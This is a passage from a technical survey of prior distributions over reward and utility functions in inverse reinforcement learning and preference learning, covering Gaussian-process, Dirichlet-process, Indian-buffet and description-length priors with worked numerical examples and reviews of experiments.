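This has limited practical effect, because telling the sets apart takes infinitely many exact coefficients. At any finite set of positions with an invertible covariance matrix, both priors give the rewards a normal distribution with positive density everywhere. If the true $\sigma$ is 10, learning the exact rewards at 50 positions typically shifts the odds against $\sigma=11$ by a factor of about 1.5. With 1,000 positions, the factor is about 5,000. Choices carry less information than exact rewards. If the observer doesn't know the rationality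 coefficient either, $\sigma=10$ with $\alpha=1$ predicts the same behaviour as $\sigma=20$ with $\alpha=0.5$, although the two priors have no reward functions in common.

Priors with the same null sets can still differ greatly. A prior centred on $100f_1$ has the same null sets as one centred on zero, because $f_1$ belongs to the RKHS. But with $\lambda_1=1$, the centres are 100 standard deviations apart, and an observer would need a great deal of evidence to move from one to the other.

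The overall variance does complicate computation. An observer who is unsure of $\sigma$ can give it a prior and use a Monte Carlo sampler that alternates between updating the reward function and updating $\sigma$. If $N$ coefficients represent the reward function, they determine $\sigma^2$ to within a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 1.4% for 10,000 coefficients. Each update can then move $\sigma$ by less than 1%, even if the person's choices reveal little about it, and a finer grid slows the sampler further. Storing the standard normals $Z_n$ instead of the rewards avoids this, because a new value of $\sigma$ then rescales the whole reward function at once.

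## Gaussian-process priors over rewards

An observer with a Gaussian-process prior can use the reward at one position to predict the reward at every other position. Suppose the prior has mean zero and a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, and the observer learns that a person's reward at position 0 on a long line is 1. The observer's prediction for position 2 then depends almost entirely on the kernel's length scale.

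### What the length scale implies

Let $u$ be the list of known rewards, $K$ their prior covariance matrix, and $k_*$ the list of covariances between them and the reward at a new position $x_*$. The reward at $x_*$ then has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean}=k_*^\top K^{-1}u,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top K^{-1}k_*.$$

With a single known reward of 1 at position 0, the mean is $e^{-x_*^2/2\ell^2}$ and the variance is $1-e^{-x_*^2/\ell^2}$.

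| Position | Mean, $\ell=1$ | Variance, $\ell=1$ | Mean, $\ell=4$ | Variance, $\ell=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Given the same evidence, an observer using a length scale of 1 learns almost nothing about the reward at position 2, while an observer using a length scale of 4 becomes fairly confident that it is close to 1.

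Far from position 0, the prediction returns to the prior mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the observer should plan with the posterior mean of the reward, so the choice of prior mean affects decisions. Suppose the reward at position 0 is −1 instead of 1. With a prior mean of zero, distant positions look better than position 0, and the planner sends the agent to places the observer knows nothing about. With a prior mean of −2, the agent stays near position 0. Adding a constant to every reward would not change which position is best, but changing only the prior mean does, because the known reward stays fixed.

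### Learning the rewards and the kernel together

In inverse reinforcement learning the observer sees actions but not rewards, so the formulas above do not apply directly. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) treats some of the rewards as unknowns to estimate. Its algorithm, GPIRL, models the reward as a function of features of the state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the nearest police vehicle. The algorithm picks points in feature space, called inducing points, and searches for the rewards $u$ at those points together with the kernel's parameters $\theta$. The GP then determines the rewards everywhere else.

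To score a candidate reward function against the demonstrations, GPIRL uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. The probability of each action follows from

$$Q(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad P(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

This model resembles the Boltzmann choice model, but the value of a state depends on all its actions, not only the best one. A state with two actions worth 1 each has a value of $1+\log2\approx1.69$, and one with ten such actions has a value of 3.30. The model can therefore explain an expert's move towards a state partly by the number of actions available there. It also has no separate rationality coefficient; larger rewards make the expert more reliable.

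The demonstrations alone would leave the rewards badly underdetermined, so the score also includes the GP's log density for $u$, which Levine and colleagues call the GP log marginal likelihood:

$$\log P(u,\theta)=-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac n2\log2\pi+\log P(\theta).$$

Here $n$ is the number of inducing points. The first term penalises rewards that the kernel makes improbable, and the second penalises kernels that allow almost any rewards. Suppose the rewards at positions 0 and 2 are 1 and 0.9. Their joint density is 2.8 times higher with a length scale of 4 than with a length scale of 1, because the longer scale makes similar rewards more likely. If the rewards are 1 and −0.9 instead, the density is about 360 times higher with the shorter scale. The algorithm maximises this quantity over $\theta$ as well as $u$, so it fits the length scale to the rewards as it estimates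 them.

With several features, one length scale is not enough. GPIRL uses an automatic relevance detection (ARD) kernel, which gives the $k$th feature its own weight $\Lambda_k$:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k\Lambda_k(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2\Big).$$

A weight of 1 on a feature corresponds to a length scale of 1 in that feature, and a weight of $1/16$ to a length scale of 4. If the weight is zero, two states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward. So by learning the weights, the algorithm learns which features the expert cares about.

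Even with $u$ and $\theta$ fixed, the rewards $r$ at the other states remain uncertain. An exact treatment would average over them:

$$P(u,\theta\mid D)\propto\Big[\int P(D\mid r)\,P(r\mid u,\theta)\,dr\Big]P(u,\theta),$$

where $D$ stands for the demonstrations. This integral has no closed form, since evaluating $P(D\mid r)$ for even one $r$ involves solving a planning problem. Levine and colleagues instead pretend that the GP's prediction has no variance and replace $r$ with its mean. In the opening example, this amounts to treating the reward at position 2 as exactly 0.135 and discarding the variance of 0.98.

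The approximation is exact if every state is an inducing point, but the algorithm inverts the matrix $K$ at each step, which takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. Using an eighth of the states reduces the computation for the inversion by a factor of 512. In their experiments, Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations and some random ones as inducing points.

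### Two additions to the kernel

Without further precautions, a reward function that is zero everywhere scores best in GPIRL. In ordinary GP regression, the data fix the values to which the kernel is fitted. GPIRL optimizes those values too, so it can set them all to zero and shrink $\beta$ to concentrate the prior at zero. With 100 inducing points, each hundredfold reduction in $\beta$ adds 230 to the log density, and the reductions can continue indefinitely. The gain eventually exceeds the loss from ignoring the demonstrations, which is bounded. For 128 observed choices among five actions, random guessing has a log likelihood at most 206 below that of perfect prediction.

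Levine, Koltun and Popović's poster for the same paper explains the related case in which the weights go to zero. Two inducing points then coincide after scaling, so their rewards must be equal, and $-\frac12\log|K|$ again goes to infinity. Their fix is to add noise to the positions of the inducing points, so that no two coincide as long as some feature has a positive weight, and to add a prior on the kernel parameters that includes the term $-\frac12\mathrm{tr}(K^{-2})$. If the 100 points are uncorrelated and $\beta=0.01$, this term is −500,000, which far outweighs the gain of 230. They also penalise large feature weights with $\sum_k\log(\Lambda_k+1)$, which favours rewards that depend on few features. This penalty gave the best results of the several they tried.

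The second addition deals with abrupt changes. The ARD kernel uses the same length scale throughout a feature's range, so it suits a reward that varies equally fast everywhere. Rewards with large flat regions and a sharp boundary between them are a poor match. Levine and colleagues pass each feature through an S-shaped curve before computing the kernel,

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-m)/c}},$$

with a centre $m$ and a width $c$ that the algorithm learns. For the earlier prohibition on going past 0.6 on the track, take $m=0.6$, $c=0.01$ and a weight of 9. Rewards at 0.1 and 0.5 then have a correlation of almost exactly 1, although the positions are far apart, while rewards at 0.55 and 0.65 have a correlation of about 0.01. The prior still excludes an exact jump, but steep drops near 0.6 are now quite probable.

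The warped kernel makes the search harder. When $c$ is small, moving $m$ slightly has almost no effect on the score unless $m$ is already near the boundary, so the algorithm can get stuck with $m$ in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues restart the search from several random points to reduce this risk.

### One reward function instead of a posterior

GPIRL starts from a prior distribution over reward functions, but it returns only the highest-scoring pair $(u,\theta)$ it finds, not a posterior distribution. For a new environment, it predicts each reward with the GP's mean. Levine and colleagues point out that the variance could be used to avoid states with uncertain rewards, or to show the expert where more demonstrations are needed, but they implement neither.

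Even if the observer used the GP's variance, a single estimate of the kernel would understate the uncertainty. Suppose length scales of 1 and 4 are equally probable. The single reward at position 0 doesn't favour either scale, because both give it the same prior distribution. Averaging over the two scales gives position 2 a mean reward of 0.51 and a variance of 0.74. An algorithm that happened to select a length scale of 4 would give a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.22.

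Later methods keep more of the posterior distribution. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) learns constraints from demonstrations and draws functions from the GP posterior, whereas earlier work used only the posterior mean. Bajgar and colleagues compute an approximate posterior over rewards (discussed in the section on neural networks).

### Objectworlds and highways

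Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on "objectworlds", 32-by-32 grids with randomly placed objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. States within 3 cells of outer colour 1 have a negative reward, unless they are also within 2 cells of outer colour 2, which makes the reward positive. All other states have zero reward, and the remaining colours are distractors.

No weighted sum of the two "near" features can represent this reward. Being near only colour 2 gives zero reward, so colour 2 must have a weight of zero. Colour 1 must have a negative weight, so the sum would also be negative near both colours.

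The algorithms received between 4 and 128 example paths of eight steps each. The actions came from the maximum-entropy model, so the simulated expert sometimes made mistakes. Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with three other algorithms: maximum-entropy IRL, which uses a linear reward; maximum-entropy IRL with a Laplace prior; and FIRL, their earlier algorithm, which constructs features but assumes an optimal expert. For each learned reward function, they computed the optimal policy and measured how much less true reward it collected than the best possible policy. They repeated each test in eight random environments and also applied the learned rewards to four new ones (ten, according to the poster).

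With 16 or more examples, which contain as few as 128 choices in a world of 1,024 states, the policies from GPIRL's rewards consistently did as well as those from the true reward. The linear methods and FIRL improved with more examples but remained worse. FIRL in particular tended to learn overly complicated rewards, because it had to find a reward function that made the expert's mistakes optimal. GPIRL still performed well with 32 examples and as many as 12 colours, where only two of the 24 distance features matter.

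The second task was driving on a three-lane highway. The true policy was to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than double the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Given between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations with discrete features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the other methods on the original highways but much better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that reproduced the behaviour on the original highways but depended on the wrong features. GPIRL also came closer than the other methods to the intended policy when people provided the demonstrations. This is a useful check because the synthetic demonstrations were generated with the same model of mistakes that the algorithm assumes.

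These results show that a GP prior can find interactions between features from few demonstrations, but not how often human values contain such interactions. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well when someone already knows features that make the reward linear. In both tasks, the features also included everything the true reward depended on. If they had not distinguished police cars from civilian ones, no kernel weights could have recovered the rule.

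### Qiao and Beling's two methods

Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, published a different algorithm, also called GPIRL, in the same year. They begin with a simpler case, in which the observer knows the optimal action in every one of finitely many states. The prior on the reward vector $r$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A reward function has a likelihood of 1 if it makes all the observed actions optimal, and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the reward functions that fit, and its most probable member minimises

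$$\tfrac12(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

subject to a set of linear inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

The solution is the reward function closest to the prior mean among those that fit the behaviour. Suppose there are two states, the expert always goes to the first, and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The behaviour then requires only $r_1\ge r_2$. If $\mu=(0.8,\,0.2)$, the solution is $\mu$ itself, which already fits the behaviour. If $\mu=(0.2,\,0.8)$, the solution is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which makes the expert indifferent. If $\mu=0$, the solution is zero everywhere. Qiao and Beling exclude this solution by requiring strict inequalities, but any reward function that fits can be shrunk arbitrarily close to zero and still fit, so the program has no minimum. In this method, $\mu$ therefore determines the size of the most probable reward,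 and often its exact values.

For incomplete and inconsistent observations, the algorithm models the rewards of each action with a separate GP over states. It turns the demonstrations into preferences by ranking the actions observed in a state above the unobserved ones. Each preference has a probit likelihood based on action values instead of total rewards. Finding the most probable rewards is again a convex problem when the kernel is fixed. The algorithm chooses the kernel parameters by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood.

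Using a separate GP for each action brings back some of the independence discussed earlier. Under the prior, the reward for braking on an icy road is correlated with the reward for braking on a wet road, but independent of the reward for accelerating on the icy road.

Qiao and Beling also give a mean and variance for the reward at a new state. Their variance formula treats the estimated rewards as if they were measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, so it depends on where the observer saw the expert act, but not directly on how much the observer could learn from the expert's choices there. The observer could be as confident about a state where all actions were nearly equal in value as about one where a wrong choice would have been much worse.

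In grid navigation tasks, the measure of success was how often an agent trained on the inferred reward reached the teacher's goal. The GP method beat Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few demonstrations, and its results varied less from run to run. In a second test, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley. The algorithm was given the expert's behaviour in only half of the states (60 out of 120 in the larger version), but the policy learned from the predicted reward got the car out about as quickly as one learned from the true reward. Both problems are small, the GP method was compared with only one other algorithm, and an agent can reach the goal even if the inferred reward is inaccurate elsewhere.

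### Learning a utility function from comparisons

Comparisons between outcomes avoid the planning problem. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) put a GP prior on a person's utility function and combine it with a probit likelihood for each answer. The posterior is not Gaussian, because an answer reveals only which utility is larger. Chu and Ghahramani therefore use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the posterior's highest point, with its covariance taken from the curvature there. For a given kernel, finding that point is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also the global one.

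A single answer is enough to show how strongly the kernel shapes the result. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives exact formulas for the posterior mean and covariance after one comparison. With a prior mean of zero, if the person prefers $z_1$ to $z_2$, the posterior mean utility at $x$ is

$$\frac{0.80}{\rho}\,\big(k(x,z_1)-k(x,z_2)\big),$$

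where $\rho^2$ is the prior variance of the difference between the two utilities plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the person says that she prefers position 0 to position 2, and the noise has variance 1.

| | $\ell=1$ | $\ell=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility at 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Mean utility at 2 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| Position with the highest mean utility | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Mean utility there | 0.43 | 0.21 |
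| Probability of the same answer if asked again | 0.72 | 0.56 |

With a length scale of 1, the observer concludes that she likes position 0. With a length scale of 4, nearby positions must have similar utilities, so the observer infers from her answer that utility rises toward negative positions and expects her to like position −3 even more. A machine that acts on the posterior mean would go to position −3, which nobody mentioned.

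The choice of approximation also affects the result slightly. Because the posterior is skewed, the exact mean of the utility difference with $\ell=1$ is 0.84, while the Laplace method gives the mode, 0.71. Ryzhov's method instead matches the exact mean and covariance after each answer and uses the resulting GP as the prior for the next. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes a way to sample from the exact posterior, which is a skewed variant of a GP.

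They also cover people whose answers fit no single utility function. One of their nine models includes a threshold below which a person cannot tell two options apart, and others allow several conflicting utilities. A GP prior can also be placed on a function that takes two options and returns the strength of preference between them. With a suitable kernel, this prior allows someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Under a prior over utility functions, such a cycle can be explained only as noise.

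### A mini-golf experiment

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used comparisons to teach a robot. They modeled the reward as a GP over a few features of a whole trajectory. Because each answer carries at most one bit of information, their algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This favors pairs of trajectories for which the answer is hard to predict from the current GP but would be easy for the person to give.

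Adding a constant to every reward does not affect comparisons, so Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary trajectory. They do this by conditioning the original GP on a reward of zero at that point, which changes the prior over preferences. They argue that fixing the reward introduces no assumption, since any reward function can be shifted to be zero there without changing the preferences it encodes, but shifting functions drawn from the original GP gives a different prior from conditioning it. With a length scale of 1, the difference between the rewards at positions 0 and 2 has a standard deviation of 1.31 under the original GP. Conditioning on a reward of zero at position 0 lowers this to 0.99, while the standard deviation for positions 10 and 12 stays at 1.31. The observer therefore expects weaker preferences near an arbitrary point. Subtracting the value at that point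 from each function drawn from the original GP would have avoided this.

In two simulated tasks, the GP learned better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster at first, but the GP reached the same accuracy.

In the main experiment, ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets distinct scores from 2 to 9. The robot varied only the speed and angle of its shot. It asked 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random ones to test their predictions. Each method then played the shot it considered best, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

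| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Mean rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP prior, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| GP prior, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Bıyık and colleagues report that both advantages of the first method are statistically significant. Accuracy differs by only six answers out of fifty, so the ratings are the stronger evidence. As with the objectworlds, the task suits a GP, because a linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme and cannot favour a target in the middle.

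The linear prior also affected which evidence the robot collected. The robot asked mostly about extreme shots, including some that missed the target area, because only those could be the best shot under that prior. An observer who uses the prior to choose questions may therefore never ask one whose answer would show that the prior is wrong.

### Recent work on preferences

According to *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), GPs are still the standard model in preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a person's favourite option through comparisons. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses essentially Chu and Ghahramani's model to match users with language models. Much of the recent progress concerns computation. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the one-step-ahead value of asking a question, which researchers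 had considered intractable, and describes cases where it works poorly.

In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), users compare exoskeleton settings within one context, such as a given walking condition. Their answers constrain differences in utility within each context but do not directly determine whether one context is better than another overall, so any estimate of the utility offset between contexts has to come from the prior's kernel.

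*DT-PBO* (2025) tests how much assuming smoothness hurts performance. It replaces the GP with a decision tree, which divides the options into regions and gives each region a constant utility with an independent normal prior. It compares the two kinds of model in searches for the maximum of eight standard test functions, using 200 noiseless comparisons after 20 initial ones. The GPs did better on the two smooth functions, Rosenbrock and Hartmann. The tree did better on three of the more rugged ones, and the results for the other three were close.

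The choice between the two priors made little difference on real data in which each person ranked ten kinds of sushi. The tree correctly predicted 88.8% of held-out comparisons and the GP 89.5%. But ten options give the priors little opportunity to produce different predictions, and a prior matters most for outcomes unlike any in the data.

### What learning the kernel leaves to the modeller

*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists kernel choice as a basic limitation of GP methods, because the choice is hard to make and heavily affects the posterior. Most of the methods above learn the kernel's parameters from the data, which removes some arbitrary choices. GPIRL, for example, learned which 2 of the 24 distances mattered, and two very different rewards close together were enough to favour a length scale of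 1 over 4 by 360 to 1.

Those odds assume that rewards are observed exactly, and answers to questions provide much less information about the kernel. With a prior mean of zero, the first answer to any comparison has a probability of one half under every length scale, so it cannot favour any of them. If the person in the table above repeats her answer, the odds shift towards the shorter scale by a factor of only $0.72/0.56\approx1.3$. With few answers, the estimated length scale depends mostly on where the optimiser started or what prior the modeller put on $\ell$.

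An observer can average over the kernel's parameters instead of picking the best ones. Chu and Ghahramani considered this but thought it might take too much computation. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes how to do it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, for a model that combines comparisons with numerical measurements. With averaging, the variance also reflects uncertainty about the parameters. But the observer still needs a prior over the parameters, and the prior over reward functions becomes a mixture of GPs.

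More data about $\theta$ also can't correct choices that lie outside $\theta$. If the modeller picks the squared-exponential kernel, every length scale gives infinitely differentiable functions. Ryzhov notes that smoother kernels typically allow faster learning but can model fewer functions, a trade-off discussed in the section on badly chosen priors. The prior mean and the list of features are normally fixed too. If the kernel has one length scale per feature, the length scales inferred from familiar situations also apply to unfamiliar ones. If a person's reward varies slowly across everyday outcomes but sharply among extreme ones, data about everyday outcomes will lead the observer to infer a long length scale and be overconfident about the extremes.

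Suppose, for example, that GPIRL learns from demonstrations of driving on a highway without police. The distance to the nearest police vehicle never varies, so the demonstrations provide almost no information about that feature's weight, and the penalty on large weights pulls it towards zero. With a weight of zero, the algorithm predicts the same reward for speeding past a police car as for speeding on an empty road, whereas with a large weight, the predicted reward near police would return to the prior mean. Both weights fit the demonstrations about equally well, so whether the agent slows down near police depends on a penalty that Levine and colleagues chose for its results on other tasks.

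## Priors over clusters, features and programs

A Gaussian process lets evidence about one situation carry over to similar situations. Priors over clusters, features and programs can also let evidence carry over from one person to another, or from a rule's known cases to its unknown ones. They don't fix in advance the number of reward functions or features in an explanation, or the length of a program.

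### Several demonstrators

Suppose an observer has recordings of 100 car journeys but doesn't know how many drivers made them. A single reward function fitted to all the journeys may describe none of the drivers, and fitting a separate one to each journey would leave very little data for each. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of journeys to share a reward function.

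The Chinese restaurant process describes the same prior one demonstration at a time. Demonstration $i$ joins an existing cluster of $c$ demonstrations with probability $c/(i-1+\eta)$ and starts a new cluster with probability $\eta/(i-1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the concentration. For each new cluster, the model draws a reward function from a base distribution, and every demonstrator in the cluster follows it according to the Boltzmann choice model. Choi and Kim's base distribution gives each feature weight an independent normal prior.

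Adding up the probabilities of starting a new cluster gives the number of clusters to expect among $n$ demonstrations before seeing any of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clusters}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}.$$

| Before any data | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clusters, 100 demonstrations | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Expected clusters, 1,000 demonstrations | 7.5 | 46.7 |
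| Probability that two given demonstrations share a reward function | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Probability that all 100 share one | 0.01 | $2\times10^{-14}$ |

An observer who doesn't fix the number of clusters therefore still has strong expectations about it. With a concentration of 10, the observer is almost certain from the start that the 100 journeys don't all come from drivers with the same values.

Under a Dirichlet process, the prior over each demonstration's reward function, taken alone, is the base distribution, so the observer still has to choose a prior over one person's values in some other way. The process adds only a crude relation between people, in which two drivers either share every weight exactly or have independently drawn weights.

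In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) draw each task's reward function from a common unknown distribution, so data about one person inform the prior for the next without making their reward functions identical. They also use a Dirichlet prior for the rewards within a single function, which makes the rewards non-negative with a sum of 1. This fixes the scale of the rewards and so separates them from the rationality coefficient. If an observer refines the grid by splitting a cell and dividing its Dirichlet parameter between the halves, the halves' total reward has the same distribution as the original cell's. But on a continuous track, a draw from the limiting process puts all its reward on countably many points, so an agent at any position chosen in advance almost surely gets no reward.

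### What Choi and Kim measured

Choi and Kim's Monte Carlo sampler alternates between two steps. For each demonstration, it proposes a cluster by the restaurant rule, drawing a fresh reward function if the cluster is new. It accepts or rejects the move by comparing how likely the behaviour is under the old and new reward functions. For each cluster, it then moves the reward function a small step up the gradient of its posterior, with added noise. If $\eta=1$ and a demonstration could join a cluster of nine others, a new reward function is as probable as that cluster's only if it makes the demonstration nine times as likely.

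In a highway simulation, three artificial drivers with different styles each supplied three 40-step trajectories. Choi and Kim measured how much value each driver would lose by following the policy learned for them. The average loss was 0.36 with the Dirichlet process and a normal base distribution, and 0.52 with a separate Bayesian IRL run for each trajectory. The Dirichlet process sampler found 3.1 clusters on average. With an older clustering algorithm, which needs a maximum number of clusters, the loss was 0.89 with a limit of six and 4.53 with a limit of three, the true number. Choi and Kim attribute these larger losses to local optima, so the comparison tests the search method as well as the prior. In a separate grid test, clustering helped little when each agent had supplied only a few trajectories.

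Choi and Kim also recorded four people playing *Mario Bros* in different styles, three times each, and found five clusters. They count one error, a coin collector's game that was grouped with the expert's games. But the "enemy killer's" three games were also split between two clusters. The reward functions for those two clusters both give killing an enemy a weight of 1.00, while collecting a coin has a weight of −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. Under a prior that allows only identical or unrelated reward functions, a small change in style can require a new cluster.

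Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested a similar sampler on a ten-by-ten objectworld. Ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and ten from an agent with the opposite preferences. With $\eta=5$, the prior mean is 8.5 clusters for 20 demonstrations, but the data outweighed the prior, and the sampler found two clusters and assigned every demonstration to the correct one.

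A sampler can evidently group people by their behavior without recovering their rewards, because the learned rewards were much worse than the sorting. Katupilla and Lakshminath scale the true and learned weight vectors to length 1 and report an average distance of 1.355 between them. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.414 apart, so by this measure the learned weights were only weakly related to the true ones. A baseline that fitted one reward function to everybody came closer, at 1.194.

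With a third kind of agent, the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for random sorting, fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. The default grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red. Changing the concentration parameter cannot separate agents whose differences never affect their behaviour.

Katupilla and Lakshminath then divided the demonstrations among several processors. Eight processors finished 100 rounds of sampling 4.79 times as fast as one, but the index dropped from 0.80 to 0.14. After each round, the program merges clusters from different processors only if their weights agree to within $10^{-6}$. The processors update the weights with independent random noise, so copies of the same cluster end up with different weights and the program counts them separately. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose to fix this fault in the merging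 step by updating all weights in one place.

### Subgoals within one demonstration

A person may also pursue several goals in turn. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses the Chinese restaurant process as a prior over ways to cluster the individual steps of a demonstration. Each cluster has a subgoal, represented by a reward function that is positive at one state and zero elsewhere. Describing complicated behaviour then takes more subgoals rather than a more complicated reward function.

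Michini and How restrict subgoals to states the demonstrator visited, so their algorithm can solve one planning problem per visited state at the start and reuse the solutions. On a 20-by-20 grid, solving these problems took 15.3 seconds. Each later iteration took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's method, so the subgoal method took less total time in runs of more than five iterations.

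In the most informative test, a simulated agent visited four places and returned to where it had started. The subgoal method found all four places, while three methods that assume a single reward function failed to reproduce the behaviour. When one reward function generated the data, the subgoal method did about as well as the others. Unlike real people, the demonstrators in these tests always acted optimally towards their current goal.

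Michini and How's published formula for updating a subgoal adds the likelihoods of the steps in its cluster, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them. This may be only a misprint, but it can change which subgoal is favoured. If two steps have likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.01 under one subgoal and 0.4 each under another, the first subgoal has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product by a factor of more than 17.

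The restaurant process is exchangeable, so it ignores where and when each step happened. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, show that this makes it nearly useless for prediction. If 60 of 100 steps aimed at goal A, the next step aims at A with probability $60/(100+\eta)$, even if the person is standing beside goal B. Šošić and colleagues propose a version in which steps close together in space or time tend to share a subgoal, and report that it beat the original on every task they tried, including one whose true reward function was not made of subgoals.

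Šošić and colleagues also object to restricting subgoals to visited states. If a recording stops before the person reaches the true goal, that goal has a prior probability of zero. Even with a uniform prior over all states, the posterior favours goals close to the end of the recorded path, because discounting makes the Boltzmann model's agent more reliable near its goal. They argue that a preference for nearby goals should be explicit in the prior, so they remove it from the likelihood by rescaling the action values in each state to run from 0 to 1.

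### Composite features

GPIRL learns which features matter but leaves the rule connecting them implicit in a kernel. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) makes that rule explicit. A modeller supplies atomic features, which are yes-or-no facts such as "within 3 cells of colour 1". A composite feature joins some of these, or their negations, with "and", and the reward is a weighted sum of composite features.

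The prior over composite features is an Indian buffet process, in which customers may take several dishes instead of one table. Here the atomic features are the customers and the composite features are the dishes. The first atomic feature joins a Poisson-distributed number of composites with mean $\alpha$ (a parameter of the buffet, unrelated to the rationality coefficient). The $m$th joins each existing composite with probability $k/m$, where $k$ is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts a Poisson-distributed number of new ones with mean $\alpha/m$. With $M$ atomic features, the expected number of composites is

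$$\alpha\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M\Big).$$

An objectworld with four colours and 32 possible distances for each has $M=128$ atomic features, and with $\alpha=1$ the expected number of composites under the prior is 5.4. Each atomic feature joins one composite on average, so the composites have about 128 conditions in total, or 24 each. Since the prior negates each condition with probability one half, such a long conjunction would rarely be true anywhere. The prior counteracts this by also giving each atomic feature a switch that can remove it from all composites, and by putting more probability on having few features switched on.

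The process allows infinitely many composites, but only $3^M$ are distinct, because each of the $M$ atomic features is present, negated or absent. Any reward function that depends on a feature the modeller did not list still has prior probability zero.

The sampler changes the switches, negations and memberships one at a time, and also proposes new composites and weights. On the objectworld, the true reward was 1 near both colours and −2 near only colour 1. The sampler learned four composites, while FIRL produced 21. Two of the four matched the true conditions exactly. The other two involved colour 3, which had no effect on the true reward, and together they made the penalty about 1.7 times as large near colour 3 as it was far from colour 3.

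The policies from these rewards matched GPIRL's when the demonstrator was optimal and did better when it sometimes acted at random, which Choi and Kim attribute to their likelihood. The policies did slightly worse on the highway. The main advantage over GPIRL is that a person can read the learned rule and notice an irrelevant condition, such as the one about colour 3.

Choi and Kim also used 500 real taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments.

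| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain in route accuracy over the shortest path came without composite features. Adding them raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the standard errors of the two accuracy figures are 0.9 and 0.7.

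One learned taxi feature includes the conditions "highway" and "not a secondary street". The second condition is redundant, since every road segment has only one type. The prior assigns probabilities to formulas, so a feature's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the formulas that describe it.

### Weighting utility functions by description length

Programs can express far more than conjunctions. Any program that reads a description of an outcome and returns a number defines a utility function. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction, halves the prior weight of a hypothesis about the world for each extra bit in its program. The same rule gives a utility function $u$ the weight

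$$w(u)=2^{-K(u)},$$

where $K(u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $u$ on a chosen universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other computer.

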